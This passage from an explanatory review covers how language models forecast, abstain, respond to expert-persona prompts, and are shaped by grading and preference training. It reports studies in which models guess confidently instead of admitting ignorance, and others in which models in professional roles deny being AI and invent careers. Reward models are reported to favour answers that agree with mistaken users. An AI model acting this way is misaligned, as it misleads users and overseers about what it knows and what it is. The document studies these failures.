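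The sports questions have a similar weakness. Stronger teams win more often, and bookmakers publish odds on most professional matches. Those odds are the closest thing to a market price, and a model that chose to search could have found them, so searching was arguably the best of the three choices. Aggarwal had no recorded outcomes for sports or weather, so couldn't check whether the models' answers were good.

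Aggarwal is also a single independent researcher who used 24 to 40 cases per condition and collected one response from each model to each prompt. The raw outputs are public, so others can check the counts. Estimating the size of the effect still requires a larger study, preferably one that offers the baseline as a fourth choice.

### Training a small model to decline

Since an instruction could make the models decline, Aggarwal tried to train Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, to decline without one. The 540 training cases were synthetic and mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unknowable cases included an impressive but useless panel. Aggarwal paired these with cases whose panel did settle the question, so that the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

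The trained model answered none of the 40 share-price questions, whatever data came with them. With only 40 cases, the true rate of answering could still be as high as about 9%. When it saw just two prices, the model asked to search in 27 of the 40 cases instead of declining. A further round of training on pairs of good and bad responses reduced this to one.

In the crypto, sports and weather tests, every unpredictable question contained the word "will" and no answerable one did, so a model could have passed by declining anything about the future. Aggarwal wrote 240 more questions to check whether the model was doing this. Some were about the future but answerable, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. Others were about the present but unknowable, such as whether a die already rolled and covered shows at least a six. The model answered 96% of the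 first kind and declined all of the second, so it had evidently learned more than to decline questions about the future, although words such as "fair" and "covered" may have helped it.

A rigid answer format undid much of this. When one prompt asked only for a decision and a probability, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and accuracy on answerable questions across eleven trained versions fell from between 89% and 99% to between 46% and 78%. The versions trained on all 540 cases still rarely answered the unpredictable questions, but many searched instead of declining. When these versions answered answerable questions, their stated confidence averaged 84%, but they were right 57% of the time.

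Versions trained without the 24 sports cases were less stable. One of the four answered all 48 crypto and weather questions that came with a panel. Its probabilities were on average 18.5 points from 50%, more than twice the average distance for the twelve larger models on the share-price questions.

Aggarwal concludes that the training works only when the format gives the model room to reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model declined or searched every time on the 40 share-price questions, where the prompt asked for a decision, then a probability, then one sentence of reasoning. A language model writes its response in order, so the reasoning came too late to affect the decision. It may matter that the prompt asks for a justification at all, or that it resembles the prompts used in training.

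The training also taught the model to abstain rather than defer to the baseline. The training examples contained only two probabilities, 90% and 10%, so the model never practised forecasting 50%. A better set might include the answer "50%, because nobody has shown they can predict this", but Aggarwal didn't test that.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

Aggarwal's explanation is that models hold reasonable beliefs but fail to act on them. Two other 2026 studies tested this more directly, on questions with known answers, and reached opposite conclusions.

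In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a scoring rule: one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong answer. They varied the penalty, λ, from 0.1 to 100 points. A model that is right with probability *c* should expect *c* − (1 − *c*)λ points from answering, so it gains by answering only if *c* is above λ/(1 + λ). This cutoff is 50% when the penalty is 1 and 99% when it is 100.

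The models went on answering almost everything. The clearest case is GPT-5-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its stated confidence averaged 86% and was fairly well calibrated, yet when the penalty was 10 or more, only 16% of its decisions to answer or abstain matched what that confidence implied. Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but this made almost no difference. Applying the cutoff afterwards, outside the model, did help.

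On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, the models' stated confidence was itself badly wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 85% confidence but got only about one answer in eight right, by a rough calculation from its calibration error. Even with the cutoff applied correctly, all ten models scored worse at high penalties than if they had always abstained. The failure there came partly from the models' confidence estimates, and not only from how they acted on them.

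*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that models' confidence guides whether they abstain from answering. The researchers first gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. A rise of ten percentage points in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain.

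GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions, but not necessarily well. Its accuracy was 63.7% on all the questions and 69.1% on those it still answered.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They measured how its activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed it hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it hardest towards high confidence.

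The swing is large, but its meaning is less certain. The researchers sorted the questions by how much more probability the model gave its best answer than the option to abstain. Their "low-confidence" direction was therefore partly a direction towards choosing that option, so we would expect adding it to increase abstention whether or not the model uses anything like confidence.

The studies differed in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

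| | Wang and colleagues | Kumaran and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Ten, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash | Four, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B |
| Measure of confidence | A number the model states | Mainly the probability behind its chosen answer |
| How the model abstains | It writes "ABSTAIN" | It picks option 5 |
| Advice in the prompt | Provide your best answer | Better to be safe than sorry |
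| Cutoff | The model must work it out from the penalty | The prompt states it, in one experiment |
| Reasoning | Allowed | A single number, with no explanation |

The most important difference between the studies is that Wang and colleagues tested whether a model abstains more when mistakes have worse consequences, while Kumaran and colleagues mostly tested whether, at fixed stakes, it abstains more on questions it is less sure about. A model that abstains below a fixed confidence cutoff, whatever the stakes, would pass the second test but fail the first.

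In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues did vary the confidence cutoff below which they told models to abstain, and the models abstained more as it rose. But they had left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Gemma also hardly responded to the first wording, so they generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% cutoff. These steps were reasonable for studying how abstention works once it occurs, but they removed the behaviour that Wang and colleagues reported, so the four sets of results can't show how often an ordinary prompt would produce it.

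GPT-4o followed the stated cutoffs only loosely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the model abstained on 47% of questions even when told to abstain only below 10% confidence.

Moon tested the wording and the cutoff separately, using twelve versions of small open models with three to eight billion parameters. Adding one line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise from 91%, but four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions also barely responded to the cutoff. This supports the idea that the studies disagree largely because they offered abstention differently. It also means a model that often says "I don't know" may be responding to the prompt rather than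 to its chance of being right.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that penalties stated in a prompt had practically no effect on how leading models answered. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models' actions did not always match their stated beliefs, even when the models were well calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Prompts can still help if they do more than announce a penalty. *I-CALM* (2026) asked models for their confidence, stated a payoff for abstaining as well as answering, and added guidance about truthfulness and humility. This made them abstain more on questions they would have got wrong while keeping many of their correct answers.

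The safer design for an advisor is to have software get a probability from the model and then apply the weighting rule. The developer still has to calibrate the system on similar questions. Moon calibrated the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions, then used that calibration with an external cutoff of 75% on another set. The models scored worse than if they had never answered.

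## Experiments that tell a model it is an expert

Moon found that adding one line to a prompt could change how often a model abstains. Developers much more often add a line that gives the model a profession. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google advises developers to assign a role, and that Anthropic and OpenAI publish examples such as "You are an expert AI tax analyst". Someone building a financial assistant will probably write something similar.

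Telling a model it is an expert might change how accurate it is, how confident it sounds, or how readily it admits what it doesn't know. For an advisor, the worst result would be more confidence without more accuracy. Most of the experiments below found little or no gain in accuracy, and one found clearly higher confidence. The evidence on admitting ignorance is indirect, because none of the experiments measured whether calling a model an expert makes it give the naive baseline less often.

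### Accuracy

Basil and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Google on the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond and on 300 questions about engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt. Some prompts told the model it was a world-class expert in a subject, while others told it that it was a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

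On the science questions, no expert role reliably improved accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. The only significant improvement came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which raised its accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. The researchers treat this as a quirk of that model, though it could also be chance, since they made dozens of comparisons.

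On the second set, all five expert roles helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineer role raised its accuracy by 8.9 points. No expert role significantly helped any of the other five models, and nine comparisons showed a significant loss. The layperson and toddler roles lowered accuracy in several models, so a prompt can evidently make a model perform below its ability, though it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

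The standard instructions described the model as "a very intelligent assistant" in every condition, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a specific expert role to that general praise, rather than to no description.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion. Expert roles generally did better than random ones, but in a model trained to reason step by step, they did more harm. The researchers suggest that roles help mainly by lengthening the prompt, which strengthens the reasoning, and that the expertise itself contributes little. They propose a system, PRISM, meant to keep the useful effects of a role without applying it to every request.

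A role can also change accuracy a great deal without adding knowledge. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical language models to decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. For 1,466 patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, telling the model it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by as much as 20 points and improved calibration by a similar amount. For 201 routine cases, the same roles lowered accuracy by about ten points and worsened calibration.

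The likely reason is that the medical roles made the models choose "emergency" more often, by up to 21 percentage points. This helps with suspected strokes, most of which presumably need emergency care, but hurts with minor complaints. The role worked much like a new base rate for emergencies. A "currency strategist" role could similarly move a model towards the forecasts that strategists usually make. Given strategists' record, there is no reason to expect those forecasts to improve on "no change".

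Telling a model to be a cautious expert wasn't a reliable remedy. Abdullahi and colleagues also told models they were "bold" or "cautious" emergency physicians. In the cautious role, one model classed more cases as emergencies than it did in the bold role (72% against 69%), while another classed fewer (85% against 87%).

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, tested how expert roles affect GPT-4o's economic forecasts. They took 2,368 descriptions of specialists in economics and monetary policy from a public collection and had GPT-4o play each specialist in 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. The survey covers inflation, core inflation, economic growth and unemployment in the euro area. Every prompt included the bank's latest press release and recent economic data. For comparison, GPT-4o also completed each round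 100 times without a description.

The descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy. The average errors with and without them differed by 0.01 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.31). The 2,368 specialists also agreed almost perfectly with each other. In a typical round, the middle half of the human forecasts for the next year's inflation covered a range of 0.3 percentage points, while the middle half of GPT-4o's forecasts were identical. Someone who consults several "experts" created from one model may therefore get the same forecast several times, without the benefit of averaging independent views.

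Two features of the experiment could have hidden an effect of the expert descriptions. The prompt without a description still told GPT-4o that it was taking part in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, so both prompts implied that it was an expert. Also, 44 of the 50 rounds took place before 2024, and GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so the model may have remembered many of the outcomes under either prompt.

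However, according to Iadisernia and Camassa, Hansen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the equivalent US survey and found that replacing detailed descriptions with a generic forecaster role made the forecasts measurably less accurate. Hansen and colleagues based their descriptions on the survey's actual participants, including their education and employers, which may explain part of the difference in results.

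### Stated confidence

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that an expert role can raise a model's confidence while leaving its accuracy about the same. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They asked for the answers in one prompt, and in a separate prompt asked the model to estimate how many of the ten it could answer correctly. They repeated this with the model playing an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person.

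All three models gave higher estimates as an expert and lower ones as a layman. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

It isn't clear whether the estimates described the model's own performance or that of the expert it was playing. A model asked to play a physicist and predict a score may sensibly estimate what a real physicist would get. But the user will get the model's answers, so being told to expect nine correct out of ten could mislead them.

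This matters for the weighting rule because software that adjusts a model's stated confidence relies on how confidence was related to accuracy in the past. If a new role raises the model's confidence but not its accuracy, the old adjustment will leave the adjusted confidence too high. A developer should therefore calibrate the model in the role its users will encounter, and recalibrate it after changing the role.

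The way a prompt asks for confidence can also greatly affect the estimate, even when the prompt doesn't assign a role. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 short factual questions, and it answered 36% correctly. It estimated its accuracy at 78% when it answered and judged itself in the same prompt, but at 25%, much closer to the true figure, when a separate prompt asked only for the estimate.

Jeon and Lee (2025), in *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities*, report that telling a model to act as an expert auditor nearly removed the link between its confidence and its accuracy. They tested Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma, a version of it trained on medical material. The models had to find sentences in 50 clinical-trial papers that matched items on CONSORT, a checklist of what such papers should report. Two other prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning or supplied examples, and confidence tracked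 accuracy best with the examples.

This is weak evidence about expert framing. The correlation over all three prompts was only 0.18 for Gemma and 0.08 for MedGemma, so it had little room to fall. Accuracy was measured as the overlap between the sentences the model chose and those human experts chose, which averaged 0.06 for Gemma and 0.09 for MedGemma on a scale from 0 to 1. Jeon and Lee also limited each paper's text to 10,000 characters, so the models may never have received many of the sentences they were supposed to find.

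The auditor role didn't consistently raise confidence either. MedGemma's average confidence was 75% as an auditor, 81% with step-by-step reasoning and 94% with examples. Gemma's averages were 91%, 90% and 70%.

### Admissions of ignorance and limits

A professional role can make a model much less open about being an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models as a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner and a classical musician. Each conversation included four questions about the source and limits of the model's expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge.

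The models acknowledged being an AI in more than 99% of responses when the prompt gave no role or described an AI assistant, and in 36.2% when it gave them a professional role. The average rate was 60.1% for the financial adviser and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. On the first question alone, the rates were 35.4% and 3.8%.

These figures measure whether a model discloses that it is an AI, not whether it admits ignorance about a forecast. Diep's scoring rule did not count general statements about limitations as disclosure. A model told it was a financial adviser would have been scored as hiding its identity if it answered "nobody can reliably predict share prices", and as disclosing it if it answered "as an AI, I expect the euro to reach $1.13".

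In one conversation Diep describes, a model playing a neurosurgeon recounted medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations, none of which had happened, but also acknowledged uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge. The prompt had told it that it had 25 years of experience, so it was partly following instructions. Still, a user might trust its view over a baseline because of the invented career.

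Diep then added a sentence to the neurosurgeon prompt telling the model to be honest if anyone asked what it really was, and disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A more general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%. The specific sentence's effect varied by model, from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5. In Aggarwal's share-price test, too, a specific instruction to judge whether the outcome was knowable did far more than a general one to be diligent. A developer who wants an "economist" to give baselines should probably ask for that directly.

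When Basil and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in the wrong field, it claimed ignorance more often. It refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of its 25 attempts at each question, typically saying it lacked the relevant expertise. The role didn't change what the model knew, so these refusals are weak evidence of which questions it could answer. They also wouldn't produce good advice about the euro. A model told it is a chemist might refuse because currencies are outside its field, while one told it is a currency strategist would have no such reason to refuse, although neither can predict the rate.

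A confident answer earlier in a conversation can also make a model less likely to abstain. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected questions that four open-weight models had answered wrongly from memory. They asked each question again with supporting passages supplied, and placed the wrong answer earlier in the conversation as if the model had just given it. The models had no search tools in this part of the study. The earlier turn stated the wrong answer flatly in one version, and in another called it a best guess and added "but I'm not sure".

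For some questions, the passage was about the right topic but didn't contain the answer, so abstaining was usually sensible. Google's Gemma 4 31B abstained on about 71% of these questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. Adding a confident earlier answer reduced that rate by 31.9 percentage points. Of the 383 questions on which Gemma had abstained, it still abstained on 190 and gave the earlier wrong answer on 160.

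Confident wording accounts for roughly 14 of the 32 points in that fall. The published averages imply that Gemma abstained on about 53% of the questions after the hedged answer, so the presence of an earlier answer, even a hedged one, accounts for the other 18.

The effect also depended on the model and on who sounded confident. Abstention fell by only 6.7 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Nvidia's Nemotron almost never abstained in any version. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. Some of that rise may be the models declining to confirm the user's claim.

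Pagadala and colleagues didn't give the models an expert role. Their result is relevant only if such a role makes a model's first answer more confident, which the model may then be slower to withdraw. An assistant that first forecasts "$1.13" might be less likely to fall back on today's rate later in the conversation, but the researchers didn't ask for forecasts.

### "Superforecaster" roles and base-rate instructions

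*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing expert framing with an instruction to use a baseline. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 yes/no questions from ForecastBench, all of which resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt only asked for a probability, and 37 other prompts each added or changed one idea.

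The table shows the prompts that matter most for an advisor. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement. The main analysis accounts for repeated questions and models, while the simpler analysis treats every forecast as independent.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 13.4 points | – | – |
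| You are a highly accurate superforecaster | 17.1 points | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | 15.9 points | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| In how many of 100 similar cases would it happen? | 15.2 points | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 13.7 points | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| You may decline to forecast | 14.7 points | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Start with a prior and update it for each fact | 19.9 points | +0.030 | +0.025 |

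The superforecaster role made the forecasts bolder but not measurably more accurate. With only 100 questions, the main analysis can't rule out an effect of about 0.01 in either direction.

Based on the spread of the forecasts, the extra distance from 50% would have raised the Brier score by about 0.013 if the forecasts had carried no information and the outcomes had been evenly split. The actual score didn't rise, so the more extreme forecasts must have been on the right side of 50% often enough to offset that penalty. A model that made equally extreme forecasts about a share price over ten days would probably just score about 0.013 worse.

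The role itself may not have caused the change. The superforecaster prompt assigned the role and "then" asked for an estimate, and that wording may have encouraged some models to reason before answering. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning without assigning a role moved the forecasts 17.2 points from 50%, almost exactly as far as the superforecaster prompt did.

A forecast further from 50% doesn't necessarily make less use of a baseline, either. One question was whether a vaccine for a particular bacterial infection would exist a week later. The base rate is close to zero, so a forecast that moved from 20% to 5% would be further from 50% and nearer the baseline.

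The two base-rate instructions did better than the expert role. Their gains were statistically significant in the simpler analysis, even after correction for the number of prompts, but not in the main analysis. The simpler analysis overstates the evidence because it treats four models' answers to the same question as independent tests.

The main analysis appears too strict. It reports a test statistic of −2.56 for the question about 100 similar cases, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. But the column of uncorrected p-values lists 0.128, which is what the p-value should be after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers seem to have applied the correction twice, giving a final value of 0.774. With only one correction, the evidence is suggestive but still not significant.

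A second experiment added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried longer prompts. A detailed superforecaster role changed the Brier score by −0.002, and combining the two base-rate instructions changed it by −0.004. Neither change was significant. In the main analysis, the only prompt with a significant effect was written by human superforecasters and asked the model to work through a series of conditional odds. It worsened the score by 0.023.

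These models could not search, so they had to recall or guess the historical frequencies. Base-rate instructions might help more when a model can look the frequencies up, and less with newer models, which de Neufville says already use base rates well.

Telling a model to start with a prior and update it can make its forecasts worse. This instruction resembles the one to start from the historical frequency, but it asks for a new probability after every piece of information. The models had no new information, so they had to supply the reasons for updating from memory. Their forecasts moved much further from 50%, and the Brier score worsened by about as much as it would have if the extra movement had been random. Hickman made a similar mistake when she listed ways that Xi Jinping might lose power.

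The prompt that allowed the models to decline told them to reply "No forecast given" if they thought they couldn't forecast the question for any reason. They gave no forecast about 40% of the time with this prompt, compared with less than 2% with the others. The published scores don't show whether they declined the right questions, because the comparison includes only the questions they answered.

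Schoenegger and colleagues tested permission to decline and the superforecaster role in separate prompts, so they couldn't tell whether a model given that role would have declined less often. Aggarwal's prompts all cast the model as an analyst's assistant, so the effect of that role is also unknown.

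## What grading and preference training reward

Prompts adjust habits that a model acquired in training. Developers train and select models partly by how their answers score with automatic graders and judges, so a model is more likely to give a naive baseline if baselines score well. Human experts face similar incentives from their clients.

### Why experts hide their ignorance

Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, model an expert who wants to look competent. A client who already knows the base rate asks the expert about something with two possible outcomes. A competent expert knows the answer to any answerable question and recognises the unanswerable ones, while an incompetent expert can do neither. After the expert responds, the client picks a number between 0 and 1 and loses the squared distance between that number and the outcome, as in the Brier score. A client who hears "I don't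 know" therefore does best by acting on the base rate, so admitting ignorance in this model has the same effect as deference.

Suppose the client can check only whether the expert was right. Half of all experts are competent, half of all questions are answerable, and the likelier outcome has a probability of 60%. If every expert without an answer said so, a client who heard "I don't know" would think there was a one-in-three chance that the expert was competent. An expert who instead guesses the likelier outcome has a 60% chance of being right, which would convince the client that the expert is competent. A wrong guess is no worse for the expert's reputation than "I don't know", because both reveal only that the expert didn't know. On average, the client would therefore put the chance that the expert is competent at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ⅓ ≈ 0.73 after a guess, compared with 0.33 after an honest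 answer. Guessing also comes out ahead with other numbers, so in this model checking outcomes alone never makes honesty better for the expert's reputation.

The result depends on the client not treating a wrong guess as proof of incompetence. Backus and Little defend this assumption by arguing that a competent expert facing an unanswerable question has the same reasons to guess as an incompetent one. Real clients may be harsher, in which case honesty could sometimes serve the expert better than guessing.

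It works better for the client to check whether the question was answerable. An expert who confidently answers an unanswerable question then looks incompetent, so a competent expert can safely admit ignorance. An incompetent expert has to gamble. Let *c* be the share of experts who are competent and *a* the share of questions that are answerable. Saying "I don't know" earns the incompetent expert a reputation of *c* if the question was unanswerable and nothing otherwise, or (1 − *a*)*c* on average. Guessing earns 1 if the question was answerable and nothing otherwise, or *a* on average. If experts also care slightly about the client's decision, all of them can be honest when

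*a* ≤ *c*/(1 + *c*)

If half of experts are competent and more than a third of the questions are answerable, the incompetent experts guess at least some of the time, though the competent ones can usually still be honest.

Backus and Little suggest that other experts could check whether anyone could have answered the question. For exchange rates, the long record of failed forecasts would serve as that check. The formula also suggests that a general assistant is harder to keep honest than a currency specialist, because most of the questions it gets are answerable and a guess is less likely to look foolish. A language model has no career to protect, but its training reward can influence it as reputation influences an expert.

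### Right-or-wrong grading

Most popular tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this teaches models to guess, since a guess can gain a point at no risk of losing one.

The errors begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that it will make mistakes on facts that follow no pattern, even if its training data contains no errors. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Next March's exchange rate does not appear in the training data at all. Later training should correct such errors, but developers judge that training largely by accuracy.

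On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A developer who compared them on accuracy alone would choose o4-mini, even though it guesses more.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, so the method would lower their scores on an ordinary leaderboard. When the researchers added an error penalty to the scoring and stated it in the question, the method improved every model's score.

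As in Wang and colleagues' test, a penalty of λ sets the confidence cutoff for answering at λ/(1 + λ), or 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for 9. Unlike most models in that test, the four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

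Penalties for wrong answers still don't reward a baseline forecast if the grader treats a probability as a failure to answer. When an event has a base rate of 30%, a model that answers "no" is right 70% of the time. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of one point for a wrong one, it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. A model that answers "30%", which is the number the user needs, earns nothing.

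### Scoring the probability instead

The Brier score avoids this because it grades the probability itself. Because it is a proper score, a forecaster who knows nothing beyond the base rate does best on average by giving the base rate. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper, so neither score needs a separate category for "I don't know".

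Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, points out that these incentives hold only on average. The right forecast for rolling a six with a fair die is one in six. Its expected Brier score is 0.139, which is better than the 0.167 for a forecast of 0%. But the 0% forecast scores better on five rolls out of six. Training on single outcomes will therefore often reward the wrong forecast, and only a large number of questions can average this out.

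### How preference training works

Many questions that people ask an assistant have no answer key, so developers also train on judges' preferences. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, outlines the usual three stages:

1. The developer trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.
2. Judges compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer they will prefer.
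3. The assistant produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers usually collect the comparisons long before a forecast's outcome is known, because they need the ratings to train the current model. In December, a judge might compare two forecasts for March, "$1.13, because the dollar is overvalued" and "about $1.09, where it is now". The judge can assess the reasoning and tone but can't know which number will be closer to the actual rate. In Backus and Little's model, this is the case where the client can check nothing.

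Waiting until March would help less than it seems. Suppose the euro follows a random walk and its three-month changes have a standard deviation of five cents. The forecast of $1.13 would then contain no information, but it would still turn out closer to the actual rate than $1.09 about a third of the time. A judge in December who knew the record of exchange-rate forecasts could choose better than a judge in March who knew only the outcome.

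The size of the judges' preference matters less than one might expect, because training can amplify it. Reward models commonly assume that the probability of answer A beating answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

where *r*A and *r*B are the two rewards. The gap between the rewards is then the logarithm of the odds that judges prefer A. If 60% of them prefer "$1.13", the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

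In the third stage, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The regularisation strength, β, sets the size of this penalty. In the standard version, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.405 multiplies the odds by e^4.05, or about 58. A model that began with even odds would then give the confident answer 98% of the time.

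| Regularisation strength | Share of confident answers if 55% of judges prefer them | If 60% of judges prefer them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% |

This example does not predict how any real assistant will behave, because training may stop well short of the best policy and a reward model has to generalise across many kinds of question. But it shows how a preference held by two judges in five can almost disappear from the finished model. Conversely, if better instructions led 60% of judges to prefer the baseline, the same training would produce the baseline 98% of the time.

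### What reward models prefer

DeVilling argues that judges mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so preference training favours fluent, confident answers over accurate ones. The argument draws on earlier studies and has no new data. One of its examples also shows how easily a critic of overconfidence can mistake a baseline for a fabrication. A user asks when a package will arrive, and a model replies that it should take three to five business days, based on typical shipping times. DeVilling calls this fabricated because the model has no access to shipping records. But if those are the typical times, the model has given a base rate and its source. It should also have told the user to check the tracking page. A judge who penalised the whole answer would train the model not to defer to the baseline.

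Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward models are commonly biased against expressions of uncertainty. They added different confidence ratings to possible responses and recorded how well the rewards tracked correctness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the bias persisted in five reward models, including the leader on a major benchmark.

The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Each answer had a direct version ("The answer is…") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…"). A good reward model may reasonably prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged correct one, but it should prefer either to a wrong answer. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers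 were wrong, all five models preferred the direct one.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias without retraining. They compared each model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, used the average difference as a direction representing hedging, and subtracted the activity along that direction before the model calculated its reward. This reduced the bias in all five models. The models still preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly without hedging, and now preferred hedged answers on questions they had ranked wrongly. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

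The repair was less reliable when answers ended with a stated confidence of low, medium or high. For one reward model, the correlation between the confidence level it preferred and whether it had picked the correct answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, the same repair strength lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half that strength left it unchanged. A developer would have to tune the repair for each reward model. Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant with the repaired rewards, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

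It is also unclear how much reward models' bias against hesitant wording affects baseline answers. "I'm not entirely sure" is a hedge, but "About $1.09, because forecasters rarely beat today's rate" is direct and gives a reason, so a reward model with this bias might score it quite well. An assistant can be sure that it has no edge over the baseline, and can say so without sounding hesitant.

A user's own opinion may be a bigger obstacle. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could rank correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the response that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Subtracting a direction didn't solve this, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. A model trained on such rewards may therefore support a user who asks it to confirm that the euro is heading for $1.20.

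### Penalising errors during training

*Honesty over Accuracy*, which found that penalties stated in a prompt had almost no effect, also tested penalties in training. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, puts the penalty λ into the training reward, so abstaining earns more than a wrong answer. The researchers used different penalties to train separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on difficult mathematics problems.

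| Training penalty | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

With a penalty of 1, the model gave about five fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only one fewer correct answer. With a penalty of 10, it gave nearly nine fewer wrong answers but about 26 fewer correct ones, which is worthwhile only if errors are as harmful as that penalty implies. On logic puzzles, a different small model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether.

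A single assistant serves users with very different stakes, so the researchers also tried training one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated. The model's behavior shifted in the right direction, but only weakly, and it did not match the models that were each trained for a single penalty.

They also used abstentions to route questions, passing any that the most cautious model declined to a less cautious one, and so on down to a model trained without a penalty. On the mathematics problems, this reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 attempts per question. This approach makes sense when a question has an answer that another model might find. If the question were about a share price in ten days' time, the same system would pass it along until a model guessed.

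Like the training that Aggarwal tried, Reinforced Hesitation teaches a model to abstain but gives no credit for a baseline.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

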